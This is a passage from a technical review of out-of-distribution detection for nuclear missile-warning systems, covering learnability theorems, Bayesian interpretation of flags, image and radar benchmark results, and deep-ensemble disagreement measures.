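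Suppose that 10% of familiar tracks and 30% of tracks from a new missile have the same brightness and duration. If α is the share of all tracks that come from the new missile, accepting every track with those readings adds 0.3 × α to the error rate, and flagging them adds 0.1 × (1 − α). The two are equal when α is 0.25. Accepting is better below that value and flagging is better above it, but either choice causes some errors. The training examples contain no information about α, so the detector can't learn which choice is better. Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for AUROC. For neural networks trained on a single familiar class, one overlapping pair in the collection is enough to make the problem unlearnable.

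Even without the overlap, for the fully connected neural networks studied, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors technically meet this condition, but a patch of 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take more than 10^240 forms. In the simplest case, the detector would have to be able to represent almost every way of dividing those forms into familiar and unfamiliar.

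Other theorems start from a particular detector. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any familiar population, there is an unfamiliar population on which the detector does no better than guessing. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains how this can happen with a detector that gives each input one score. Many different inputs share a score, so an unfamiliar population can produce the same distribution of scores as the familiar one. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs will then flag 5% of the unfamiliar ones. These proofs show that such populations exist, but not that a warning centre is likely to meet one by chance. An adversary who knew how the detector worked could search for one.

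### Conditions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They relax the definition so that a method may keep collecting examples until it has enough, even if nobody can set a limit on the number in advance. The table shows what they proved. "Bounded" means the familiar data fit within a region of known width.

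| What engineers can assume | Can a detector learn? | Can they calculate in advance how many examples are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The populations do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Only if the familiar data are bounded |
| They do not overlap, and one of them is smooth | Yes | Only if the familiar data are bounded |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not with two or more measurements per input | No |
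| As above, and familiar inputs are not concentrated on the region's edge | Yes | No, even if the data are bounded |

A lack of overlap is not enough because any finite set of examples has gaps, and an unfamiliar input could lie in any of them. If the detector accepts inputs in the gaps, it may miss unfamiliar ones, and if it flags them, it will also flag new familiar inputs that fall there. Every method has an expected error rate of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of populations. With ten unfamiliar tracks in 110, that is 8.3%, only slightly better than the 9.1% from accepting everything. A detector can do better on easier pairs, as the one in the example does, slightly.

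If the gap is known, however, the detector can draw a ball around each training example, with a radius equal to the gap, and accept whatever falls inside. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and needless flags become rarer as the balls fill the familiar region. But the number of examples needed can be enormous. For bounded data, the proof divides the region into fewer than (2√n × R/τ)^n small cubes, where n is the number of measurements per input, R is the limit on the region's width and τ is the gap. If the gap is a tenth of R and needless flags must stay below 5%, about 155,000 examples are enough with two measurements. With ten measurements, the same calculation gives about 10^21 examples. Real data may need far fewer, especially if the measurements tend to vary together.

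A population is smooth if its density changes no faster than a known rate. If the unfamiliar population is smooth and has zero density wherever familiar inputs occur, few unfamiliar inputs can lie close to familiar ones. If the familiar population is smooth instead, the detector can accept only the regions where training examples are dense.

A region is convex if it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. If the region of familiar inputs is convex, the detector can accept everything that lies between its training examples. This works when each input is a single measurement, but with two or more, the familiar inputs may be concentrated along the edge of the region. If they lie on a circle, for example, a shape made by joining any finite number of them will miss almost all the others.

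Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a "no free lunch" theorem for collections of populations flexible enough to divide arbitrarily large sets of readings in any way. Suppose there are 3,000 possible readings, of which 2,000 are familiar, and the detector has seen 1,000 examples. At least 2,000 readings remain unseen, and the examples don't show which 1,000 of them are unfamiliar. If α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, no method with a fixed number of examples can guarantee an error rate below the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2 for such a collection. When α is at most a third, the smaller value is α, which is the error rate without a detector.

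These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice partly because nobody chooses the test data to defeat them. A missile warning system can't rely on this, because an attacker chooses what to launch.

### Which conditions missile-warning data could meet

Only boundedness is easy to show, because every sensor has a minimum and maximum reading, so the data fit within a known range. But it only helps to calculate how many examples are enough once a gap or smoothness has made detection learnable.

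A known gap between faulty readings and real tracks is plausible for some sensor faults. Garbled numbers may lie far from any real track, and engineers could estimate the distance by breaking equipment on purpose. No one can guarantee such a gap for foreign missiles, because a near-OOD missile could produce some of the same readings as a known one. Fang and colleagues leave near-OOD detection as an open question and conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different settings.

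Smoothness is plausible too, because random noise blurs the readings. However, the same noise tends to spread familiar readings into the range of unfamiliar ones, which breaks the condition that the populations must not overlap. Convexity is the least realistic, because it would make anything halfway between a small missile and a large one count as familiar, even though a new medium-sized missile could fall there.

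A system can avoid some of these limits by studying the new inputs before it answers. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee against arbitrary changes in the data must either assume some structure or let the system abstain. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) takes the second course, with an algorithm called Rejectron that receives labelled familiar examples and a batch of new inputs without labels:

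1. Train a classifier on the familiar examples.
2. Look for a rival classifier that agrees with it on the familiar examples but disagrees on many of the new inputs.
3. Reject the inputs on which they disagree, and repeat until no such rival remains.

If the correct labels follow a rule from a known family, the method limits both errors on new inputs and the rejection of familiar ones, however different the two populations are. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a newer algorithm with the same aims. Neither method can guarantee answers for many of the new inputs. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) describes such a guarantee as impossible in general because the populations may be very different. In a mass attack, a batch of new tracks would appear within minutes, and the system might correctly abstain on all of them, leaving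 the crew to identify them without its help.

### Four events behind a flag

Since no large nuclear attack has ever taken place, a real one might look as unfamiliar as a strange but harmless event. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, discuss systems meant to predict an attack before any missile is launched. They write that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate one, so machine learning could at best report that some behaviour was outside the norm. A country preparing to strike first may also look much like one preparing to retaliate against a strike it expects. More data would not separate these two cases if they differed only in the leaders' intentions.

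The situation is better after launch, because sensors can measure the missile itself. But a flag on a track still has several possible explanations, and some false reports will produce no flag.

| Event | Is a flag likely? | What the crew can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Yes, if the readings are garbled; no, if they look plausible | The data are odd, and a comparison with another sensor may reveal the fault |
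| Strange harmless event | Yes, if it differs enough from the training data | The event is odd, but it could be an attack |
| Strange real attack | Yes, under the same condition | The event is odd, but it could be harmless |
| False data that look familiar | No | Nothing, and the lack of a flag may be wrongly reassuring |

The crew needs other evidence to tell an unusual attack from an unusual but harmless launch, such as the missile's heading, the number of launches and the political situation. Radar can help rule out a satellite fault, but it also detects harmless rockets. To guard against false data, the crew has to check where the data came from, because the detector examines only what the data look like.

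The wording of a flag could make these checks easier. Horowitz and colleagues argue that crews are less likely to trust a display blindly if it shows what the sensor measured, such as "flash", than if it labels the event a "launch", though this leaves the crew with more to interpret. A flag could likewise list the unusual measurements, because the word "unfamiliar" alone gives the crew nothing to check. It could read, for example, "Plume brighter than any in the training data".

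### How much a flag changes the probability of attack

Bayes' rule shows how much a crew should change its estimate after a flag:

odds of attack after a flag = odds before × (chance of a flag in an attack / chance of a flag otherwise)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one track in 10,000 belongs to an unfamiliar kind of attack, and that the detector flags 40% of these tracks and 5% of ordinary harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10 million tracks.

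| | Tracks | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar attack | 1,000 | 400 |
| Ordinary and harmless | 9,999,000 | 499,950 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 500,350 |

Of the 500,350 flagged tracks, 400 belong to an attack. A flag therefore raises the probability of attack eightfold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,250. Without a flag, the probability falls only to about 1 in 15,800, because the detector misses 60% of the attack tracks. A raid of 100 missiles would not provide 100 independent chances of detection, since the detector would tend to flag or miss missiles of the same type together.

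The starting probability matters more than the flag. In a severe crisis, a crew might reasonably start at 1 in 100, and the same flag would raise that to about 1 in 13.

The table leaves out strange harmless events. Suppose these make up 1% of the harmless tracks and the detector flags 40% of them, the same share as for attacks. Before any flags, there are about 100 strange harmless tracks for each attack track. The flagged tracks include 39,996 strange harmless ones and 400 from attacks, so the ratio is still about 100 to one, and the flag gives no further evidence of an attack to a crew that already knows the track is strange.

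This ratio also limits how much a better detector could help. A perfect one would flag every strange track and no ordinary ones, but only about one flag in 101 would come from an attack. No laboratory test of the detector can measure the true ratio, because it depends on how often countries attack and how often odd but harmless things happen. Leaders may also respond differently to the same probability. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Chinese officials worry more about missed attacks than false alarms, while the opposite is true of US officials. A Chinese crew might therefore be more likely to treat an unexplained flag as dangerous.

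### Could simulations make an attack familiar?

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, list the lack of real data on nuclear war among the problems of training automated nuclear systems. Data from missile tests could fill part of this gap, because a missile burns the same fuel and obeys the same laws of motion in a test as in an attack, and countries have watched one another's tests for decades. Training allows a model to "generalize to similar data" (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025), and a single track from a real attack might be very similar to one from a test. A simulator could combine test tracks into attacks of any size.

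*Learning to Test* (2026), which deals with instability in physical systems, shows that this argument requires some reason to believe that new conditions are connected to those engineers have already observed. Two systems can behave identically under all the observed conditions even though only one stays safe under new ones. Because the observations are the same for both, a test that wrongly flags the safe system at most 5% of the time will also catch the unsafe one at most 5% of the time. More observations under the old conditions won't help, because, as *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) points out, sampling never reveals labels outside the sampled region.

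Physics is a good guide to the flight of a known missile, but it is much less helpful for predicting an attacker's choices, which might include new engines, decoys, jamming or a cyberattack on the warning system itself. Engineers could test part of a simulator by predicting a missile's plume using only the intelligence available before its first flight, then comparing the prediction with the recorded plume. A good match would support using the simulator for other new missiles, but it would show little about what the sensors and software would register during hundreds of launches within a few minutes.

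A model can also reflect the fears of the people who supply its data. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of a US first strike. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' belief in US aggression. Horowitz and colleagues describe how the program's results then reinforced that belief. Simulated attacks could have the same fault if planners include only the kinds they already expect.

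Adding simulated attacks to the training data also changes which events the detector flags. A real attack that resembles the simulations becomes familiar, so the classifier can label it instead of abstaining. But false data that imitate an attack, like those on the 1979 test disk, become familiar too. Leaving the simulations out makes the detector more likely to flag both the false data and the real attack they imitate.

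## Laboratory tests of detectors built from one network

The simplest OOD detectors calculate their scores from numbers inside an already trained classifier. Researchers have tested dozens of these scores, mostly on photographs. In the easiest tests, the best detectors accept about 1% of unfamiliar images as familiar, and in the hardest they accept more than 60%.

### How the scores work

A typical image classifier first turns an input x into a long list of numbers, its features φ(x), which capture such things as edges, textures and shapes. It then combines the features into one number for each label, the logit z. The softmax formula converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which the classifier treats as probabilities:

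p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

K is the number of labels. Five common scores start from these quantities:

| Score | Formula | Suggests an unfamiliar input when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | largest p_k | Low |
| Maximum logit | largest z_k | Low |
| Energy score | log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) | Low |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | smallest value over classes c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) | High |
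| Nearest neighbours | distance from φ(x) to the k-th nearest training example | High |

Here μ_c is the average of the features in class c, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. (Strictly, the energy is minus the number in the table, which mathematicians call the log-sum-exp.)

The scores can disagree about the same input. With three labels, compare these logits:

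| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 2 | 2.41 |
| (10, 9, 8) | 0.665 | 10 | 10.41 |
| (1.31, 1.31, 1.31) | 0.333 | 1.31 | 2.41 |

In the top row, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The largest probability is therefore 7.39/11.11, or 0.665, and the logarithm of 11.11 is 2.41. Adding 8 to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels out in the softmax but not in the log-sum-exp. With thresholds of 0.7 for MSP and 5 for the energy score, MSP flags the input with logits (10, 9, 8) and the energy score accepts it. The energy score can't distinguish the bottom row from the top row, although the network's probabilities slightly favor one label in the top row and are equal in the bottom one.

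MSP depends only on the gaps between the logits, while the other two logit scores also depend on the logits' size. Neither approach is clearly better. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that scores sensitive to the size of the features consistently showed promise in large tests. But *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a network trained on 200 classes of photographs, MSP had a lower FPR95 than the energy score on near OOD images (55% against 60%), and the two were almost equal on far OOD images, at about 35%.

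Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the average for each class, allowing for how much each feature usually varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 16. A difference of 2 from the class average adds 4 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature, but only 0.25 if it is in the second. The method works best when the features of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes have the same covariance.

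The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that features follow a bell curve. It is the distance from an input's features to those of, say, the 100th nearest training example. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found that the bell curve fits some networks much better than others, while a nearest-neighbour distance was at or near the best for all of them. However, they were trying to catch a classifier's mistakes on familiar classes, not to detect unfamiliar inputs. They report that detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs, including Mahalanobis distance, are worse than MSP at catching those mistakes. A warning system that has to check both whether a label is right and whether an input is unfamiliar will probably need two scores.

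Shin and Kim also explain that, in one network with 768 features, a small change to the features immediately affects MSP in only one direction. Small changes in the other 767 directions barely affect it, so an input can be odd in many ways without lowering the network's confidence.

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these scores measures the probability that an input came from outside the training population. The logit scores measure how uncertain the network is about which of its labels to give, and the distance scores measure how unusual the features are. The underlying problem is that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. A network that separates cars from trucks need not learn how a dog differs from a truck. Likewise, a classifier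 that can tell two missiles apart by how long their engines burn need not learn anything else about their plumes.

One team trained a network to label photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. The team then tested it on photographs of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the dogs from the trucks.

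Being unsure of a label is also different from being unfamiliar with the input. ImageNet-1k, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that most large tests use, includes many pictures of several objects at once. Networks label these pictures with low confidence because more than one object could be named, even though the pictures are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared them with pictures of objects from outside the 1,000 classes, the logit scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Close-ups of striped surfaces caused the opposite problem, because networks often labelled these unfamiliar pictures with high confidence, and the scores did no better than chance.

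The largest of these tests used 14 networks, with ImageNet-1k as the familiar data and three unfamiliar collections: ImageNet-OOD (objects from other classes), Textures (close-ups of surfaces) and iNaturalist (wild plants). FPR95 averaged 66.5% for MSP and was above 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score and entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the labels. A random detector would have an FPR95 of 95%, so detectors using these scores did better than chance, but they still missed most of the unfamiliar images. Larger networks tended to do better. With the maximum logit, a small network accepted 85% of ImageNet-OOD as familiar, while the largest, pre-trained on a vast collection of images from the internet, accepted 45%.

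The team found the same problem in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96% accurate on familiar text, but for sentences taken from image captions, its FPR95 was 95% to 96%, which is what random scores would achieve.

These failures could be due to poor scores or to features that lack the necessary information. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Engineers couldn't build one for a missile nobody has seen, but it roughly indicates how well any score based on those features could do. Even with the largest network, the oracle fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC when separating ImageNet-1k from ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong. The oracle is linear, so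 it can divide the features only with a flat boundary, and a more flexible classifier might find differences that it missed.

The existing scores fell well short of the oracle because they gave weight to features that didn't help. In another test, the team used examples from each unfamiliar collection to choose how many of the main directions of variation to keep. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the choice that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising Textures and iNaturalist. If the same is true of plumes, a detector tuned on one new missile might be worse at recognising the next.

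The argument shows only that these scores can fail. A network that has to separate 1,000 classes will learn many features, some of which also help in recognising other things, and according to the paper, pre-training on many classes generally helps. A missile classifier might have only a dozen labels, and in that respect it would be more like the network that confused dogs with cats than like the large networks.

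### Attempts to repair the scores

One way to try to improve a detector is to add a logit score to a distance score, since each may detect inputs that the other misses. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on Textures for some networks but gave no consistent advantage on the other collections. If a network gives dogs and cats the same features, it also gives them the same logits, so combining the scores can't separate them.

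Another method is to add an "anything else" class and train the network on examples of it. The team trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A missile classifier would have the same limitation. Training it on examples of aircraft and forest fires might teach it to put other aircraft and fires in the extra class, but not a new kind of missile.

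Outlier exposure uses additional examples in a different way. It keeps the original labels but trains the network to give them all equal probabilities whenever the input is one of the additional examples, or outliers:

training loss = classification error on familiar inputs + α × departure from equal probabilities on outliers

α sets the weight given to the outliers. The benefit varies greatly between tests. The table shows the FPR95 that Wan and colleagues report on near OOD images for MSP on an ordinary network, standard outlier exposure, and their own version of outlier exposure. Their version lets the network give slightly higher probabilities to the labels that an outlier most resembles.

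| Familiar data | MSP | Standard outlier exposure | Wan and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 48% | 20% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 55% | 31% | 30% |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | 55% | 53% | 51% |

The choice of outliers probably explains part of the large gain on CIFAR-10. They came from Tiny ImageNet, and the near OOD test included other classes from the same collection. Wang and colleagues also found that outlier exposure, the best method on standard benchmarks, performed poorly in larger tests.

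Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, it improved the detection of most unfamiliar classes, though not of handwritten digits. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of the familiar classes, such as blurred or noisy ones. A satellite's images change as its sensor ages, and crews would want the classifier to still label known missiles correctly. Li and colleagues advise engineers to decide which changes a network should tolerate and which it should flag. Designers make networks insensitive to harmless changes, such as a shift in an object's position in the picture, so a network's output gives little evidence of them.

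A density model doesn't use a classifier. It learns how probable each input is in the familiar population and flags the improbable ones. Its weakness is that an input's probability among familiar data doesn't show how probable it is elsewhere. Suppose each input is a single number, and familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A model that describes the familiar inputs perfectly rates −2 and +2 as equally improbable, although +2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A completely wrong model, centred far to the left of 0, would rate larger numbers as more improbable and reach 0.92, the best possible score in this case.

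The choice of units also matters, because changing from brightness to the logarithm of brightness can change which inputs have the lowest density. The level of detail the model learns matters as well. In a collection with equal numbers of cats and dogs, but 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. A model that learned the frequency of every breed would treat ordinary dogs as 100 times stranger than cats. Li and colleagues found that making one density model fit the familiar data less well steadily improved its ability to detect unfamiliar images. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting images from iNaturalist but failed badly on those from Textures.

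### Why results range from 1% to over 60%

Most of these studies treat one dataset as familiar and others that share no labels with it as unfamiliar. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark that supports 35 detection methods, follows this procedure and reports results separately for near and far OOD. Many recent papers use *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). The same detector's results can vary widely from one unfamiliar dataset to another.

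Some of the best recent detectors use vision-language models, which learn from captioned images to match pictures with words. The detector compares a picture with the names of the familiar classes and with a long list of other words, the negative labels. Its score is

total similarity to familiar names / (total similarity to familiar names + total similarity to negative labels)

A low score suggests that the picture shows something else. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) improved the choice of negative labels in a detector called InterNeg. The table compares InterNeg with two ordinary classifiers from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, in which Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested each classifier with 21 detectors. ResNet50 is an older network trained only on ImageNet-1k, and EVA02-L is a larger one with much more pre-training. Their columns give the lowest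 FPR95 among the 21 detectors. Both papers take their familiar images from ImageNet-1k but use slightly different sets.

| Unfamiliar images | InterNeg | ResNet50, best of 21 | EVA02-L, best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.4% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Textures (far) | 18% | 34% | 21% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 32% | 45% | 5.8% |
| NINCO (near) | 61% | 59% | 17% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 70% | 73% | 33% |
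| Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) | Not tested | 80% | 65% |

InterNeg is nearly perfect on iNaturalist, but it accepts almost a third of the images in OpenImage-O, which the benchmark also classes as far OOD. The labels "near" and "far" are therefore only a rough guide to difficulty. Results also depend on the network, since EVA02-L accepts 17% of NINCO, while InterNeg and ResNet50 accept about 60%.

InterNeg performs well partly because it adapts during the test. When it rejects a picture with high confidence, it can turn that picture into an additional negative label for scoring later ones. Across four far-OOD datasets, its average FPR95 was 14% with this step and 24% without it. The first time a new missile flew, a warning system would have no earlier examples of it to learn from.

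Pre-training can expose a network to images that a test treats as unfamiliar. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that developers used to pre-train many networks, including EVA02-L. Li and colleagues saw a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD among networks with this pre-training, even though their accuracy on the familiar classes barely changed. EVA02-L accepts 19% of ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 64% for ResNet50. Developers of missile-warning systems have no comparable archive of missiles that have not yet flown.

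Choosing the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results also overstates how well a detector would perform in service, because an engineer would have to choose one before knowing what inputs it would receive. For EVA02-L, the best detector on OpenImage-O and NINCO was an improved form of Mahalanobis distance, but on other collections it was a logit score or a combination.

### A benchmark made from labelling errors

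Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest of these collections because its pictures come from ImageNet itself, where the original labellers gave some pictures one of the 1,000 labels even though they show something else. One picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small aquarium fish. Researchers who relabelled all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet-1k test set could not assign 2,597 of them to any class. Rozumnyi and colleagues then had two annotators examine each of these, using reverse image searches and descriptions written by a language model. A third annotator helped settle disagreements.

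The annotators concluded that 655 of the pictures showed an identifiable object from outside the 1,000 classes. Another 962 did contain an object from those classes, and the annotators couldn't agree on a definite label for the remaining 980. Because the 655 come from the same source as the pictures of familiar objects, a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style to flag them.

The team tested all 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from a very large network using a version of Mahalanobis distance. The best detector for ResNet50 had an FPR95 of 80%. With only 655 pictures, chance could shift these figures by up to about four percentage points, which is far too little to explain the gap between this collection and the others.

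These rates aren't typical of near-OOD images in general, because a person had already mistaken every picture in the collection for a familiar class. But similar cases could well occur in missile warning. If a country fitted a new upper stage to a known missile, even experts might at first mistake its launch for one of the old type.

Vision-language models did somewhat better, depending on their negative labels. The eight models tested had an average FPR95 of 78% without negative labels and 75% with dictionary words chosen for being unlike the familiar classes. When the labels were 20 close relatives of each familiar class, named by a language model, the average fell to 59%, and the best model's FPR95 was 51%. With the correct names of the objects in the unfamiliar pictures as labels, the average was 14% and the best model's FPR95 was 6%.

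This result makes Li and colleagues' conclusion seem less discouraging for these models, because the models' features can distinguish most of the unfamiliar objects if those objects are on the list. For missile warning, the nearest equivalent would be a list of possible new missiles from intelligence analysts. It would help with the types on the list, but an OOD detector is meant to catch missiles that the analysts did not anticipate.

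### How benchmark errors distort the results

Labelling errors also affect the older collections, but in the opposite way, because some of their "unfamiliar" pictures contain familiar objects. Accepting such a picture is correct but counts as a failure in the test. Suppose a detector accepts 12% of the truly unfamiliar pictures and 95% of the familiar ones. If one in ten pictures in the unfamiliar collection contains a familiar object, the detector's measured FPR95 will be 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 20%.

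The researchers who made NINCO checked 400 pictures from each of 11 popular collections and removed every one that contained an ImageNet-1k object. Only 2,715 of the 4,400 remained. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the full collections with these cleaned samples, using EVA02-L and the best detector in each case:

| Collection | FPR95, full | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.2% | 0.5% |
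| Textures | 21% | 9.7% |
| SSB-easy | 30% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 33% | 24% |
| Species | 40% | 15% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48% | 36% |
| Average of all 11 | 22.6% | 12.2% |

Cleaning almost halved the average, so detectors are better than the older tests suggested. This may slightly overstate the improvement, because a picture of an unfamiliar subject is likely to be harder when there is a familiar object in the background. Some of the failures that Li and colleagues found on Textures are probably also errors in the collection. Such errors don't explain the networks' worse results on ImageNet-OOD in the same study, because its makers checked every picture for familiar objects.

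Errors in the collections explain only part of the spread. After cleaning, the best results for EVA02-L were still 0.5% on iNaturalist, 36% on IN1k-OOD and 65% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Most of the remaining difference seems to come from how closely the unfamiliar objects resemble familiar ones.

### Tests on radar and infrared data

None of the public tests described here is known to use missile-warning data. The closest ones use radar and infrared images of military vehicles. Many test open-set recognition, in which a classifier must either name an object or reject it as unknown. This research goes back at least ten years. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) lists a 2016 study of radar images and a 2017 study of high-range-resolution radar, which records how strongly different parts of an object reflect along the line of sight. The resulting profile is probably closer to what a missile-tracking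 radar could provide than an image of a parked tank is.

Most of the radar images come from MSTAR, a US collection of ground vehicle images that researchers have used for decades. They were made with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from a moving antenna into a detailed picture. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) repeatedly chose seven of ten MSTAR classes at random as familiar and treated the other three as unfamiliar, along with some easier images, some of them synthetic. With more training examples of each familiar class, the detector became much better at flagging the three held-out classes as unfamiliar, but its results on the easier images hardly changed. This is discouraging for missile warning, where near OOD inputs matter most and examples are scarce.

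*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) also started from seven known classes. Every method in its comparison did worse once unknown vehicles appeared. The methods best at telling the known classes apart also tended to be best at rejecting unknown vehicles, so improving the classifier may improve the detector too.

A detector can also be too sensitive. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a nearest-neighbour test on networks for recognising vehicles in radar images. The researchers measured distances from an enlarged set of 10,000 simulated images and set the threshold so that the detector flagged between 1% and 2% of that set. When they tested it on the 1,345 original simulated images, which cover a wider range of viewing angles, it flagged between 45% and 94% of them, depending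 on the network and the number of neighbours. The networks still classified these images very well on average, so most of the flags would be needless in a warning centre.

In the same paper, one network's detector flagged 66% to 75% of the original simulated images but only 25% to 30% of the real MSTAR images. These results suggest caution in using a detector to check how realistic simulated attacks are, because an image's distance from the training data depended on more than whether it was real.

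*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022), by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the Army Research Laboratory, used a US defence collection of infrared and visible images of vehicles. Their method first finds the known class that best matches the target. A second classifier, trained for that class alone, then decides whether the target belongs to it. The standard methods worked reasonably well at ranges up to 1,000 metres but got worse at longer ones, where the targets were smaller and the network learned even the features of known vehicles poorly. The new method did better than many of the others. A warning satellite may be tens of thousands of kilometres from the missile, so its detector would have to rely mainly on how the plume's brightness changes over time, which these tests don't cover.

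Civilian radar tests are further from missile warning but show what a more realistic trial might look like. *MCROOD* (2023) used a small indoor radar to recognise people walking, sitting and standing. The unfamiliar objects included fans, swinging curtains and a robot vacuum cleaner. The researchers collected training data in ten rooms and tested the system in six others, so the test included new surroundings as well as new objects.

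Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design US nuclear weapons, published a short study of how an OOD detector could work alongside an uncertainty estimate. *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions* (Doak and Darling, 2022) used artificial two-dimensional points instead of sensor data. Doak and Darling drew three overlapping groups of points from bell curves and trained a simple classifier on two of them, leaving the third as an unknown class. The uncertainty estimate was high near the boundary between the two known groups but low in regions with few training points, even where the groups overlapped and the classifier had little basis for confidence.

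The detector compared how crowded each point's surroundings were with those of its neighbours, and marked isolated points as unfamiliar. Doak and Darling used the two measures to sort predictions into four categories:

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Far from the boundary, with plenty of similar training data | Close to the boundary between known classes |
| Unfamiliar | Far from the boundary, with little or no similar training data | Close to the boundary, with little or no similar training data |

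Chow's rule fails to refer unfamiliar points that have low uncertainty. If a display showed both familiarity and uncertainty, the crew could also see why the system had referred a track. If a track is familiar but uncertain, the crew can concentrate on choosing between known missiles, whereas an unfamiliar track may be none of them.

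## Laboratory tests of disagreement between models

A system can check a classifier by comparing its labels with those of other networks. If the networks label the same track differently, at least one is wrong, and the system can refer the track to the crew. But networks that agree may all be making the same mistake, and experiments with software and language models show that shared mistakes are much more common than they would be if errors were independent.

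### How to measure disagreement

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately for the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell recommend five networks in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). All five learn from the same data, but each starts from different random settings and receives the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, another way to make their predictions vary, made the results worse. Such a sample usually contains only about 63% of the original examples, and networks generally do better with more data.

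The average alone doesn't show whether the members disagree. If it is 0.5, every member may be unsure, or half may be sure of one label and half of the other. Entropy, the measure of spread mentioned earlier, can separate these cases:

entropy of a prediction = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_K ln p_K)

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy measures the uncertainty in the members' individual predictions, which can come from noisy sensor data, for example. Mutual information measures the disagreement between members. It estimates epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right. The table shows three cases with two labels, "missile" and "not a missile".

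| Probability of "missile" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members say 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Half say 0.99 and half say 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All members say 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

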